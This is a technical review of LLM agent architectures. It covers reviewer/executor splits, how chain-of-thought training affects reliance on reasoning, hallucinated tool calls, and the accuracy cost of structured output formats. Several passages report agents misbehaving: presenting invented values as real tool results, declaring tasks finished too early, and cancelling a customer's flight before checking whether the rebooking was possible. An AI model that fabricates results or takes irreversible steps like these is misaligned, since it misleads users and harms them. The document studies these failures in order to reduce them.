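| Version | Errors that came back | Realism of debugging | Overall realism | Average steps |
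|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist and Executor | 86.2% | 2.46 | 2.44 | 29 |
| Both roles in one call | 65.3% | 1.76 | 1.88 | 26 |

Merging the roles cut the recurrence of errors by 21 percentage points. Individual runs varied by about 20 points, but with 50 runs per version, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The student's language scored 2.62 for realism in both versions, so the merged agent still sounded like a beginner while fixing more of its errors. Removing either stage's memory changed the recurrence rate by at most three points.

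This is some of the best evidence that a separate call can make an action stage stick to a plan, and it comes from a system in which many of the plans are wrong. BEAGLE needs a low rate of correction ($k$ in the formula above), which the online shop should avoid.

The ablation changed the instructions as well as the number of calls, since a merged agent can't receive a directive from another stage. Some of the effect may therefore come from telling the model to implement rather than diagnose. The ablation also doesn't show how often the Executor followed its directives, because an error can recur for other reasons.

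### Training can make the prompt matter more

BEAGLE uses models as released. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before acting and found no trend towards greater dependence on that reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on ALFWorld, on ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments) and on BFCL, a benchmark for tool calls. For the first stage of training, they used successful runs by GPT-5.4 as examples. Some models went through reinforcement learning instead.

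At various points in training, the model produced two actions for the same situation. For the *CoT action*, it wrote its chain of thought first. For the *prompt action*, its reply was pre-filled with the tag that opens an action, so it had to choose immediately. If training mainly taught the model to use its reasoning, the CoT action should have improved more than the prompt action.

Training with chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning also taught the models to choose better actions without it. Actions chosen with and without CoT improved in parallel, and the two agreed more often as training went on. The CoT actions stayed better, but their lead did not grow. The same was true when the agents played through tasks they hadn't trained on, and when GPT-5.4 compared the two actions in the same situation. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched human judgement in 93 of 100 checks.

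That alone doesn't mean that the models used their reasoning less, so Liu and colleagues also tested what happened when the prompt and the reasoning favored different actions. They replaced the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen text that had led to a different action, cut that text off at various points, and then made the model choose an action. Models from later in training more often chose the action that the prompt alone would have produced. They also relied on the prompt more in unfamiliar kinds of task than in familiar ones, perhaps because their reasoning was worse there.

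Greater resistance to a random text may be an improvement, because reasoning from another situation can refer to objects that aren't present, and a well-trained agent should disregard it. A more informative test would use a plausible but wrong analysis of the current situation, as a faulty review would be. Following the reasoning isn't always desirable. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to put a cool tomato in the microwave and had already picked it up, but it reasoned that it should examine the tomato again to check its temperature.

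### Attention is weak evidence of influence

Liu and colleagues also measured attention, which is how heavily a model weights information from each earlier token when it produces the next one. While the model was writing its action, nearly 80% of the attention went to the prompt and the rest to the reasoning. They attribute this partly to prompts being much longer, but prompt tokens also made up more than half of the most heavily weighted positions.

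The 80% figure doesn't show that the prompt had four times as much influence. Suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens and the reasoning has 200. If every token received the same weight, the prompt would get about 95% of the attention. With 80% on the prompt, each reasoning token gets five times as much as each prompt token:

$$\frac{0.20 / 200}{0.80 / 4000} = 5$$

A large attention weight also need not change the action, since the weight may fall on text that makes no difference to the choice. A single word such as "refuse" can determine the action with a small share of the attention. These averages across all layers can't distinguish the two cases. Changing the text and seeing whether the action changes is a much better test.

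The measurements of training signals have a similar weakness. When the model learned from its actions, 73% to 85% of the signal reached it through the prompt tokens, but this share is also a total over all tokens, so it depends on length. Still, other evidence suggests that long prompts matter. On three sets of mathematics, medical and science questions with much shorter prompts, agreement between answers with and without reasoning did not rise much during training.

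### Training the reasoning without the action

If learning from the action strengthens the shortcut from prompt to action, then leaving out some of that learning should weaken it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained on the reasoning alone in a random 30% of examples and on both reasoning and action in the rest. They applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, with these scores on kinds of task that the models hadn't seen in training:

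| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, some actions left out | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, some actions left out | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The changed training helped in all six comparisons. On familiar tasks it made less difference, between 0 and 0.04. Results on the conflicting-text test also changed as expected. With the new supervised training method, the models no longer became more likely over time to stick with the prompt's action.

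The gains are more convincing in ALFWorld than in ScienceWorld. In supervised training with Qwen3-8B, the ALFWorld score rose from 0.55 to between 0.60 and 0.63 when Liu and colleagues left out the action in 10% to 70% of examples. The same settings gave 0.24 to 0.27 in ScienceWorld, against 0.25 for ordinary training, so the choice of setting mattered as much as the method. Leaving out actions also gives the model less to memorise, so it could do better on new tasks without relying more on its reasoning.

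### Why the experiments seem to disagree

These results appear to contradict the swap tests described earlier, in which small models acted on borrowed reasoning even when the prompt contradicted it. All the experiments inserted the borrowed text as if the model had written it, so that can't explain the difference, but several other factors could.

The first is training. The models in *Computation, Not Memory* and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* had no extra training on file locks or mazes. Liu and colleagues trained their models on the same kind of task they tested, and the later versions resisted the inserted text most. Without such training, a model may have little to go on except the reasoning, while one trained on many similar examples already has a strong first guess.

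The prompts also differed in length and content. The maze and file-lock prompts were short, whereas the ALFWorld prompt listed recent steps and every permitted action, which often makes the next move easy to guess. The swapped file-lock reasoning was about the right files with one fact changed, so it was far more believable than text taken from another situation.

Both results are matters of degree. In the file-lock study, the reasoning affected the probability of the move more than the history did, but the history still had an effect when the reasoning was held fixed. Liu and colleagues report a trend during training, and reasoning still improved the trained models' actions.

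In a two-stage agent, the review is part of the action stage's prompt. A model that has learned to rely on its prompt could therefore use the review, the observations next to it, or habits from training that have nothing to do with reviews. A developer would have to test the particular model and prompt to find out which it uses.

One way to test whether the action stage uses the review is to run it twice from saved situations, once with a correct review and once with a review that contains one wrong fact and a matching wrong recommendation. The first run estimates $d$, how often the action stage departs from good reviews, and the second estimates $k$, how often it corrects bad ones. For longer plans, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) offers a scoring guide. A judge divides the plan into parts and checks how many the agent completed, without considering whether the plan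 was good or the task succeeded. If the agent openly revises its plan, the judge uses the new version. A high score is desirable only if the plans are good too, since BEAGLE's Executor would ideally score well while repeating the same programming error.

### Stages that run at different speeds

The action stage may also read an outdated review because the two stages run at different speeds. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner design, which is based on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The Talker talks to the user, while the Reasoner plans, calls tools and stores its beliefs about the user in a shared memory. The Talker normally replies using the latest stored belief, even if the Reasoner is still working on a new one,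 so that the user doesn't have to wait.

In the notation used here, the fast stage draws its action from

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\text{act}}(a_t \mid o_t, r_{t-j})$$

where $j$ is the number of turns by which the review is out of date. The action stage sees the new observation, so nothing is hidden from it, but the analysis it reads belongs to an earlier situation. As the file-lock study showed with old notes, a model can keep acting on such an analysis after the facts have changed.

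Christakopoulou and colleagues tried the design as a sleep coach, with Gemini 1.5 Flash in both roles. In one conversation, the user asks for help planning a relaxing bedroom and then for a plan to deal with noise and light. The stored belief still places the conversation in an early phase, when the coach is getting to know the user. The Talker doesn't wait for the Reasoner and produces a generic list that includes earplugs and blackout curtains. The belief changes to the planning phase only after the user asks for smaller steps and resources. The Talker then waits and passes on the Reasoner's more detailed plan, which includes links to videos.

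Christakopoulou and colleagues call the first reply a snap judgement. To prevent such replies, they make the Talker wait whenever the stored belief is that the conversation is in the planning phase. But that same belief may be out of date. In the example, the user asked for a plan in the first message, and the rule had no effect because the Reasoner hadn't yet registered the request. They suggest that the Talker should eventually decide for itself when it needs the Reasoner. They report example conversations but don't measure how often either stage goes wrong.

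Waiting after every message would remove the problem, but also the speed advantage. A shop could instead wait only before certain types of action. A fast stage could greet customers and ask for an order number at any time, while anything that commits the shop to a refund would require a review that covers the latest message. The Talker-Reasoner design already does part of this, because only the Reasoner calls tools. The Talker therefore can't issue a refund based on an outdated belief, though it could still promise one.

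## Does a reasoning pass reduce hallucinated facts and tool calls?

Reasoning before an action reduces some hallucinations and increases others. Models that reason first usually misread their observations less often, and some skip fewer of the tool calls they need. But they can also be more likely to call a tool when none is needed or none fits, and some training for reasoning makes this much worse. The benefit depends on what the reasoning has to mention and on whether the prompt contains the necessary evidence.

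### What an agent can hallucinate

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts agent hallucinations into five classes. Reasoning hallucinations are plausible plans with faulty logic or no support. Perception hallucinations are false readings of the environment. Memorization hallucinations come from storing or retrieving the wrong information, and communication hallucinations are false messages between agents. In execution hallucinations, the agent picks a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't fit, or calls a tool with wrong, missing or invented arguments.

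Three faults matter most for the online shop's agent. It can invent a fact, such as the kettle's delivery date. It can invent a tool or an argument for one, such as an order number. It can also make a pointless tool call or skip a necessary one, for instance by deciding on a refund without looking up the order.

*StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent runs. The share was 46.6% in failed runs and 32.3% in successful ones, so agents often recover from these calls.

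An error in a review can also affect every later step. Lin and colleagues describe an agent with a belief $b_t$ about its situation, a goal $g$ and a memory $m_t$. Leaving out rewards, each round works like this:

$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g), \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = L(b_t, m_{t+1}, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The agent uses its belief to form a plan $p_t$, acts on the plan, and uses the old belief as one of the inputs to the new one. In a two-stage agent, the agent writes out its belief and plan in the review. If it writes that the kettle is 14 days old instead of 41, it plans a refund, issues it, and stores a note that the order was within the limit. When the customer later asks about another item from the same order, the agent may rely on that note in its next review. If each review has a 2% chance of adding a lasting error, and nothing corrects it, the chance of at least one after 20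 steps is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%.

### ReflAct and what the reasoning must mention

Kim and colleagues designed ReflAct to keep an agent's belief accurate by changing what the agent writes before it acts. They prompt the ReAct agent to think about its current condition and plan its future actions, and the ReflAct agent to reflect on its state in relation to the task goal. In a game where the agent must put a spray bottle on the toilet, the ReAct agent writes that it has found the bottle and should take it next. The ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle, and is therefore closer to placing it on the toilet. ReflAct is a single-pass agent because the reflection and the action come from one call.

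Kim and colleagues tested ReflAct on 134 ALFWorld games, 211 ScienceWorld tasks and 20 text adventures from the Jericho collection. Each cell shows the success rates in percent without reasoning, with ReAct and with ReflAct.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 / 85.1 / 93.3 | 50.2 / 55.9 / 57.8 | 10 / 20 / 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 / 53.0 / 66.4 | 21.8 / 37.0 / 37.0 | 5 / 15 / 20 |
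| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 / 29.1 / 60.5 | 14.2 / 27.5 / 33.2 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 / 81.3 / 83.6 | 46.4 / 53.1 / 58.8 | 5 / 10 / 20 |

ReflAct was never worse than ReAct, but its gains varied widely. It doubled Llama-3.1-8B's success rate in ALFWorld, but the larger Llama solved only three more games there, and GPT-4o solved only four more tasks in ScienceWorld. In Jericho, a single game is worth five points.

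An ablation with Llama-3.1-8B shows that extra text alone does not explain ReflAct's gain. In ALFWorld, agents that only stated their current state, their goal or both succeeded in 20.9% to 29.9% of games, at best about the same as ReAct's 29.1%. Adding a thought about the next action raised this to 39.6%, still far below ReflAct's 60.5%. In ScienceWorld, all of these variants did worse than ReAct. The gain seems to come from having to relate the state to the goal. This fits the file-lock experiment, in which a correct table of facts helped much less than the model's own reasoning.

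However, some of ReflAct's advantage over ReAct in ALFWorld could come from reasoning more often. In the worked examples in the ALFWorld prompts, ReAct has a thought before only three of its six actions, while ReflAct has a reflection before all six. The advantage is smaller in ScienceWorld, where both examples include reasoning before every action.

ReflAct also reduced hallucinated actions, even though its reasoning was slightly longer than ReAct's. Kim and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if the game rejects it, for example with "Nothing happens". This includes attempts to take an object that isn't there, but not actions that are possible but pointless, such as searching the same cabinet twice.

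Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to the two-stage design, in which a separately trained model wrote a description of the state that replaced the agent's own thought before each action. Performance fell, which they attribute to incorrect guidance from the other model.

### Judging that a tool is needed and calling it

*From Knowing to Acting* tests whether agents call tools for good reason. In the "knowing" test, the model may not use any tools and has to list the ones it would need. In the "acting" test, it works on the same task freely, and the software records which tools it calls. Both results are sets of tools, which the benchmark compares with the correct set $T$ by their overlap:

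$$J(X, T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}$$

If a task needs an order lookup and a parcel tracker, and the model lists the order lookup and a weather service, the overlap is one tool out of the three across both lists. When a task needs no tools, the model gets full marks only if it lists none.

The benchmark has 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 require external tools throughout, 398 need none (translation, for example), and 368 combine both kinds of work. The *directional gap* is the share of tasks with a right judgement and a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgement and a right action. These are the results in percent for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that thinks first:

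| Tasks | Version | Both right | Only judgement right | Only action right | Both wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External tools | Direct | 53.23 | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.61 | +42.58 |
| | Thinking | 92.16 | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.18 | +1.96 |
| Mixed | Direct | 0.27 | 3.80 | 8.15 | 87.77 | −4.35 |
| | Thinking | 2.22 | 4.17 | 13.33 | 80.28 | −9.16 |
| No tools needed | Direct | 6.28 | 1.76 | 38.94 | 53.02 | −37.18 |
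| | Thinking | 4.77 | 19.85 | 13.57 | 61.81 | +6.28 |

On the external-tool tasks, the smaller gap reflects a real improvement. Both versions nearly always identified the need for a tool, but the thinking version acted correctly in about 94% of tasks, compared with 55% for the direct version.

On tasks that need no tools, the thinking version of Qwen correctly refrained from calling one only 18% of the time, against 45% for the direct version. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate also fell with thinking, from 21% to 11%. The simplest explanation is that thinking made these models more likely to call tools in general, which helps only when a tool is needed. The needless calls added time and expense but rarely ruined the result, since the thinking version of Qwen still completed 93% of these tasks.

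Mixed tasks were hard for every model. With thinking, Qwen still got both parts wrong in 80% of them, down from 88%, although the scoring is strict and the tools it called often overlapped with the correct set. GPT-5.5 judged correctly far more often but then acted wrongly in 57% of mixed tasks. Reasoning doesn't always close the gap on external-tool tasks either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a gap of +44.51 on those tasks, slightly larger than the direct version of Qwen had.

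The knowing test resembles a reviewer stage because the model analyses the task without acting. GPT-5.5's results on mixed tasks suggest that such a review could help its action stage. The benchmark didn't test this, because the model didn't have its earlier judgement when it acted.

### Training for reasoning can increase tool hallucination

The main contrary evidence comes from Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*. They took 296 tools, wrote requests that each require one of them, and then withheld the required tool. In one test the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response is to admit that the task is impossible. A model judge counts a hallucination if the tested model invents a tool or uses the irrelevant one.

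| Model | Version | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| | Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| | Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| | Thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| | Thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Both trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B went through reinforcement learning with the same data and rewards, and differed only in whether they had to write their reasoning first. Hallucination also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model on school mathematics problems, with no tools involved. The think-first training made the model worse at recognising when it had no tool to use, but its score on a separate tool-calling benchmark rose from 13.6 to 23.5, and its ability to follow instructions barely changed.

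Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning itself is most closely associated with the increase. But the think-first version also learned its training tasks much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28. If those tasks nearly always had a suitable tool, learning them better would also make a model more likely to act as if one were available. In the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt for reasoning models also includes an instruction to think and then call functions, which may encourage a call.

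The Qwen3 results are more relevant to a reviewer stage because the weights stay the same and only the reasoning changes. All four rates rose when thinking was on, but with 296 requests per test, only the increase from 36.2% to 56.8% is clearly too large to be due to chance. Adding a reasoning pass to an existing model therefore seems much less risky than training one in this way.

The damage from training was hard to undo. An explicit instruction to use only the tools provided lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and hallucinated answers lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

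Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, explains the problem by what training and benchmarks reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, then guessing is never worse than declining. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ should then answer only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

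With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions on which training for reasoning reduced appropriate refusals by an average of 24%, though across only two pairs of models. The argument also implies that the harm comes from rewarding answers and never refusals, so reasoning trained with different rewards may not reduce appropriate refusals.

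### Results with newer models

Tests on newer models also give mixed results. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about simulated worlds, where software can check the answers against the world's true state. In small grid worlds, thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on directly observable facts from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its error rate on the consequences of events, such as where a fire would spread, from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates moved in the same directions. This may be because a model can reread an observed fact, while a prediction requires intermediate steps that the model can make up.

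In the same study, thinking helped more clearly on questions about long records of terminal commands, a more realistic setting. Sonnet 4.6 improved from 79.2% to 86.2% correct at the highest thinking level, and GPT-5.5 improved from 86.4% to about 95% at every level. GPT-5.5 remained weak on questions whose correct answer was "cannot determine". With medium thinking, it got 23.1% of them wrong, compared with under 3% of each other kind. It did worse on the "cannot determine" questions at three of the four thinking levels than it did without thinking.

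Written descriptions could also mislead the models. In one grid world, Opus 4.6 made errors in 28.4% of cases without a notice board and in 42.0% with one that correctly explained the rules. An accurate review may not improve a decision if the model handles the extra text badly.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) found a benefit from reasoning in agents that operate a desktop computer. Given software tools in addition to the usual clicking and typing, a thinking model completed more of the 309 tasks, while its non-thinking counterpart completed fewer. The non-thinking model ignored useful tools, made up tool names and declared tasks finished too early. This is consistent with the results of Yin and colleagues, whose tests never include a suitable tool, because a model that looks harder for a way to use tools will do well only when a suitable one exists.

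*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem only after acting. For example, when a customer asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, the agent cancelled the flight before discovering that it couldn't make the new booking.

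### What a review can catch without outside evidence

In 63% of these pairs, the reason to refuse was visible in the request or the list of tools. In the other 37%, the agent could discover it only by using tools. A review adds no evidence of its own, so it cannot catch a problem in this second group before the agent has used tools.

An example from Kim and colleagues shows the difference. A ReflAct agent holding a lettuce at the countertop correctly noted that it had to cool the lettuce, then tried to use the fridge from where it stood, which did nothing. In its next reflection, the agent concluded that it had to be at the fridge, and it went there. The first reflection was accurate about the agent's position and goal, but the agent worked out what it had missed only after the game rejected its action.

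| Hallucination | Can a review catch it from the observation? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the kettle's age as 14 days | Yes | The order record in the prompt |
| It plans to use a tool that the shop doesn't have | Yes | The list of available tools |
| It supplies a delivery date that the lookup left blank | Yes, if it checks for missing data | The blank field |
| It relies on a record that has since changed | No | A new lookup |
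| It reports a refund that never went through | Only if the payment result is in the prompt | The payment system |

Models often overlook missing data unless something makes them check. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. The model answered dishonestly in 14.10% of 688 cases, nearly always by presenting an invented or unusable value as the answer. It gave no dishonest answers with the standard prompt when the tool reported an error, but gave them in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success with the value blanked out.

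Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write one line before its answer, saying whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without requiring this line, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Like ReflAct, the status line worked by specifying what the model had to write, and it needed no second call. But every retrieval in the experiment failed, so the results don't show how often the model would mark a successful retrieval as failed.

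A reviewer stage can remind the action stage which tools exist, but a pre-execution reviewer or ordinary software has to check the call itself. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing each call with the registry of tools and their permitted arguments. *ToolRLA* (2026) combined such a check on tool names with a full list of tools in every prompt and training examples of recovery from errors. Invented tool calls fell from about 8% to under 1%, though reinforcement learning between the two measurements may have contributed. A registry check can reject a call to a nonexistent refund tool, but it will accept a made-up order number in the correct format. To catch the made-up number, the software has to look up the order. *StateMirror* similarly recommends checking a call's assumptions against the real environment before running it.

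Sometimes the surrounding software causes the hallucination. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs by proprietary models in which no tool ever ran. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. The software could prevent this without any review by stopping the model as soon as it writes a call and returning the real result before it continues.

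## Does it help to reason in free text first and format the action afterwards?

Many smaller and older models are more accurate when they reason in free text before writing a structured answer, while most recent models lose little or nothing by reasoning and formatting at once. The benefit rarely depends on a second call, because a single-pass agent can write its reasoning as ordinary text and then its tool call. Agents that must reason inside a structured format or go straight to the tool call risk losing accuracy. Nearly all of the evidence comes from exam-style questions, so it may not carry over to agents.

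### Why a format could affect the answer

A tool call usually has to be in JSON, a format for data in named fields inside braces. To refund the kettle, the shop's agent might have to write `{"order_id": "K-4471", "amount": 39.90}`, and a missing quotation mark would make the call unreadable. If the agent also has to reason inside these fields, it must keep the structure valid while it works out what to do. A two-stage agent can write its review in plain text and leave the JSON to the action stage, so the split could help even if the reasoning is no better.

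*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-text answers with three ways of getting structured ones: instructions to use a format, a "JSON mode" that forces the output to be valid JSON, and a two-step method in which the model answers in plain text and then converts its answer to the required format. On reasoning tasks, JSON mode usually did worst, and the two-step method nearly matched free text for most models.

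One cause of the losses was field order. In a task that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered without reasoning. Unreadable output was not the general cause, since Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on this task even though software could read almost all of its JSON answers.

JSON mode did as well as free text, and sometimes better, when the model had to pick from a fixed list, such as 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented some errors. Choosing one of a shop's five tools may be more like picking from such a list than solving a mathematics problem.

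### Is the prompt or the decoder to blame?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the loss as a difference:

$$\text{format tax} = \text{performance in free text} - \text{performance in the required format}$$

The experiments covered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones. The tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

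The tax has two possible sources. The prompt asks for a format, which may change how the model reasons. The software may also use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. If $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, the constrained probability is

$$p_{\text{con}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ allowed}]}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ allowed}]}$$

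Suppose the next token must be a number, and the model gives "39" a probability of 0.5, "40" 0.2 and the word "the" 0.3. The software removes "the", and the other two probabilities rise to about 0.71 and 0.29. The software only checks whether a token is allowed at that point, so it can steer the model into a sentence the model would not otherwise have started.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They compared free text with a prompt that requested a format, then added constrained decoding to the same prompt. In the open models, requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the prompt alone.

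Structured answers were also shorter, by a median of 162 tokens. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, which suggests that the format request cuts reasoning short or redirects it. About a quarter of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong in a structured format. Some of these would probably have changed in a second free-text run too, because the models answered each question only once and the sampling was fairly random.

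Other researchers divide the blame differently. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes the format tax to the decoder and not to the request. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, by contrast, prove that the decoder can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer in the required format, $x$ the prompt and $r$ a finished piece of reasoning. Then

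$$P_{\text{con}}(y^* \mid x, r) = \frac{P(y^* \mid x, r)}{Z} \ge P(y^* \mid x, r)$$

Here $Z$ is the product of the probabilities the model gave to allowed tokens at each step of $y^*$, so it is at most 1. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as an error.

An action stage that receives a finished review meets the main condition, because the reasoning is complete before the constraint applies. Suppose that without the constraint, the stage would write the right call with probability 0.72, a valid but wrong call with probability 0.18, and a call that is malformed from its first token with probability 0.10. The constraint rules out the malformed calls, which raises the probability of the right call to $0.72/0.9 = 0.80$ and that of a wrong call to $0.18/0.9 = 0.20$. The increase in wrong calls matters more for actions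 than for exam answers, because a malformed refund call does nothing, while a wrong one pays out money.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the format constraint can help or harm when it also covers the reasoning. In an extreme case from Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when software forced the model to write XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem.

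### What a second pass recovers

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating reasoning from formatting. In the first, one call answers in free text with no mention of a format, and a second call rewrites the answer. In the second, a single call uses built-in thinking before it writes the structured answer. The table compares both methods, for the six open models, with a single call that doesn't use thinking.

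| Method | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second formatting call | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 | +6.8 points |
| Built-in thinking | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 | +9.2 points |

The second call looks safer partly because the figures for thinking include its general effect on accuracy, which is unrelated to format. The smaller OLMo model, for instance, fell from 69.3% to 51.7% on logic puzzles when it thought first, even though it answered in free text. Compared with free-text answers that also followed thinking, requiring a format lowered accuracy by at most 3 points on average for every model and task. In a separate writing test, LaTeX still lowered the quality of the prose even after thinking.

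In most cases, the second call's answers were slightly more accurate than the free-text answers it started from, by up to 8 points. The second prompt also contained the original question, so the model may have corrected or completed some answers as well as formatting them. An action stage that reads both the review and the observations could likewise correct or complete the review.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the approaches on the last-letters task, using six Qwen models. The two-step approach scored 13 to 21 points higher than reasoning inside JSON for four of the models. Reasoning inside JSON scored higher for the other two, by 6 points and by less than 1 point. The second step always used Qwen3-32B, which is larger than any of the six models, so it may have corrected some of their mistakes.

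The commercial models in Lee and colleagues' study had much smaller losses to recover. GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average when the prompt included a format request, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. Most of the gain for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano came from the logic puzzles, where a template with a reasoning field seems to have made them work through the clues more carefully.

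### When the format is heavy and space is short

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss depends on how much spare capacity a model has for the task. The main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems from a competition mathematics benchmark. The JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value, name possible pitfalls, verify each step and suggest an alternative method, all in nested fields.

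A prompt that long could itself cause errors. Fan therefore added a control that asks for the same content in ordinary prose under labelled headings. These are the percentages correct, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Short request to reason step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

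Haiku's accuracy fell 8 points with the extra content and another 28 with the JSON. Sonnet did equally well in every format, although the two models were almost equally accurate with the short prompt. Fan points out that on problems both models solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku needed 665, which left Sonnet more room for the extra fields.

Most of Haiku's loss came from the length limit. Responses could have at most 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached that limit. Nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% reached it and accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its accuracy with the short prompt. A length limit can also greatly reduce accuracy without JSON. Verma reports that Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% on school mathematics with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 51.6% with a limit of 256.

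Truncation doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy. None of its responses reached the output limit, and a higher limit raised its JSON accuracy only from 34% to 36%. For this model, reasoning and filling in the fields seem to interfere with each other.

The size of the schema (the set of required fields) also mattered. With only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for free reasoning in the same batch. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with those two fields, about the same as its 59.0% for free reasoning, but fell to 47.1% with a medium schema and 36.3% with the full one. This probably explains why formatting did not lower Haiku 4.5's accuracy in Lee and colleagues' study, which used simple schemas and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

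Sonnet's resistance is less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan reran the full schema in the test of schema sizes, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% the first time. Its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but users of that service would still have had the lower accuracy.

### Delayed formatting

Fan also told the models to solve each problem in plain text and only then write the JSON. The share of the lost accuracy that this recovered is

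$$\frac{\text{delayed} - \text{simultaneous}}{\text{free reasoning} - \text{simultaneous}}$$

Haiku scored 54.3% with simultaneous JSON, 82.0% with delayed JSON and 89.0% with free reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.4%, 56.7% and 59.6% in the same three conditions. Delaying the JSON therefore closed about 80% of the gap between simultaneous JSON and free reasoning for Haiku, and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

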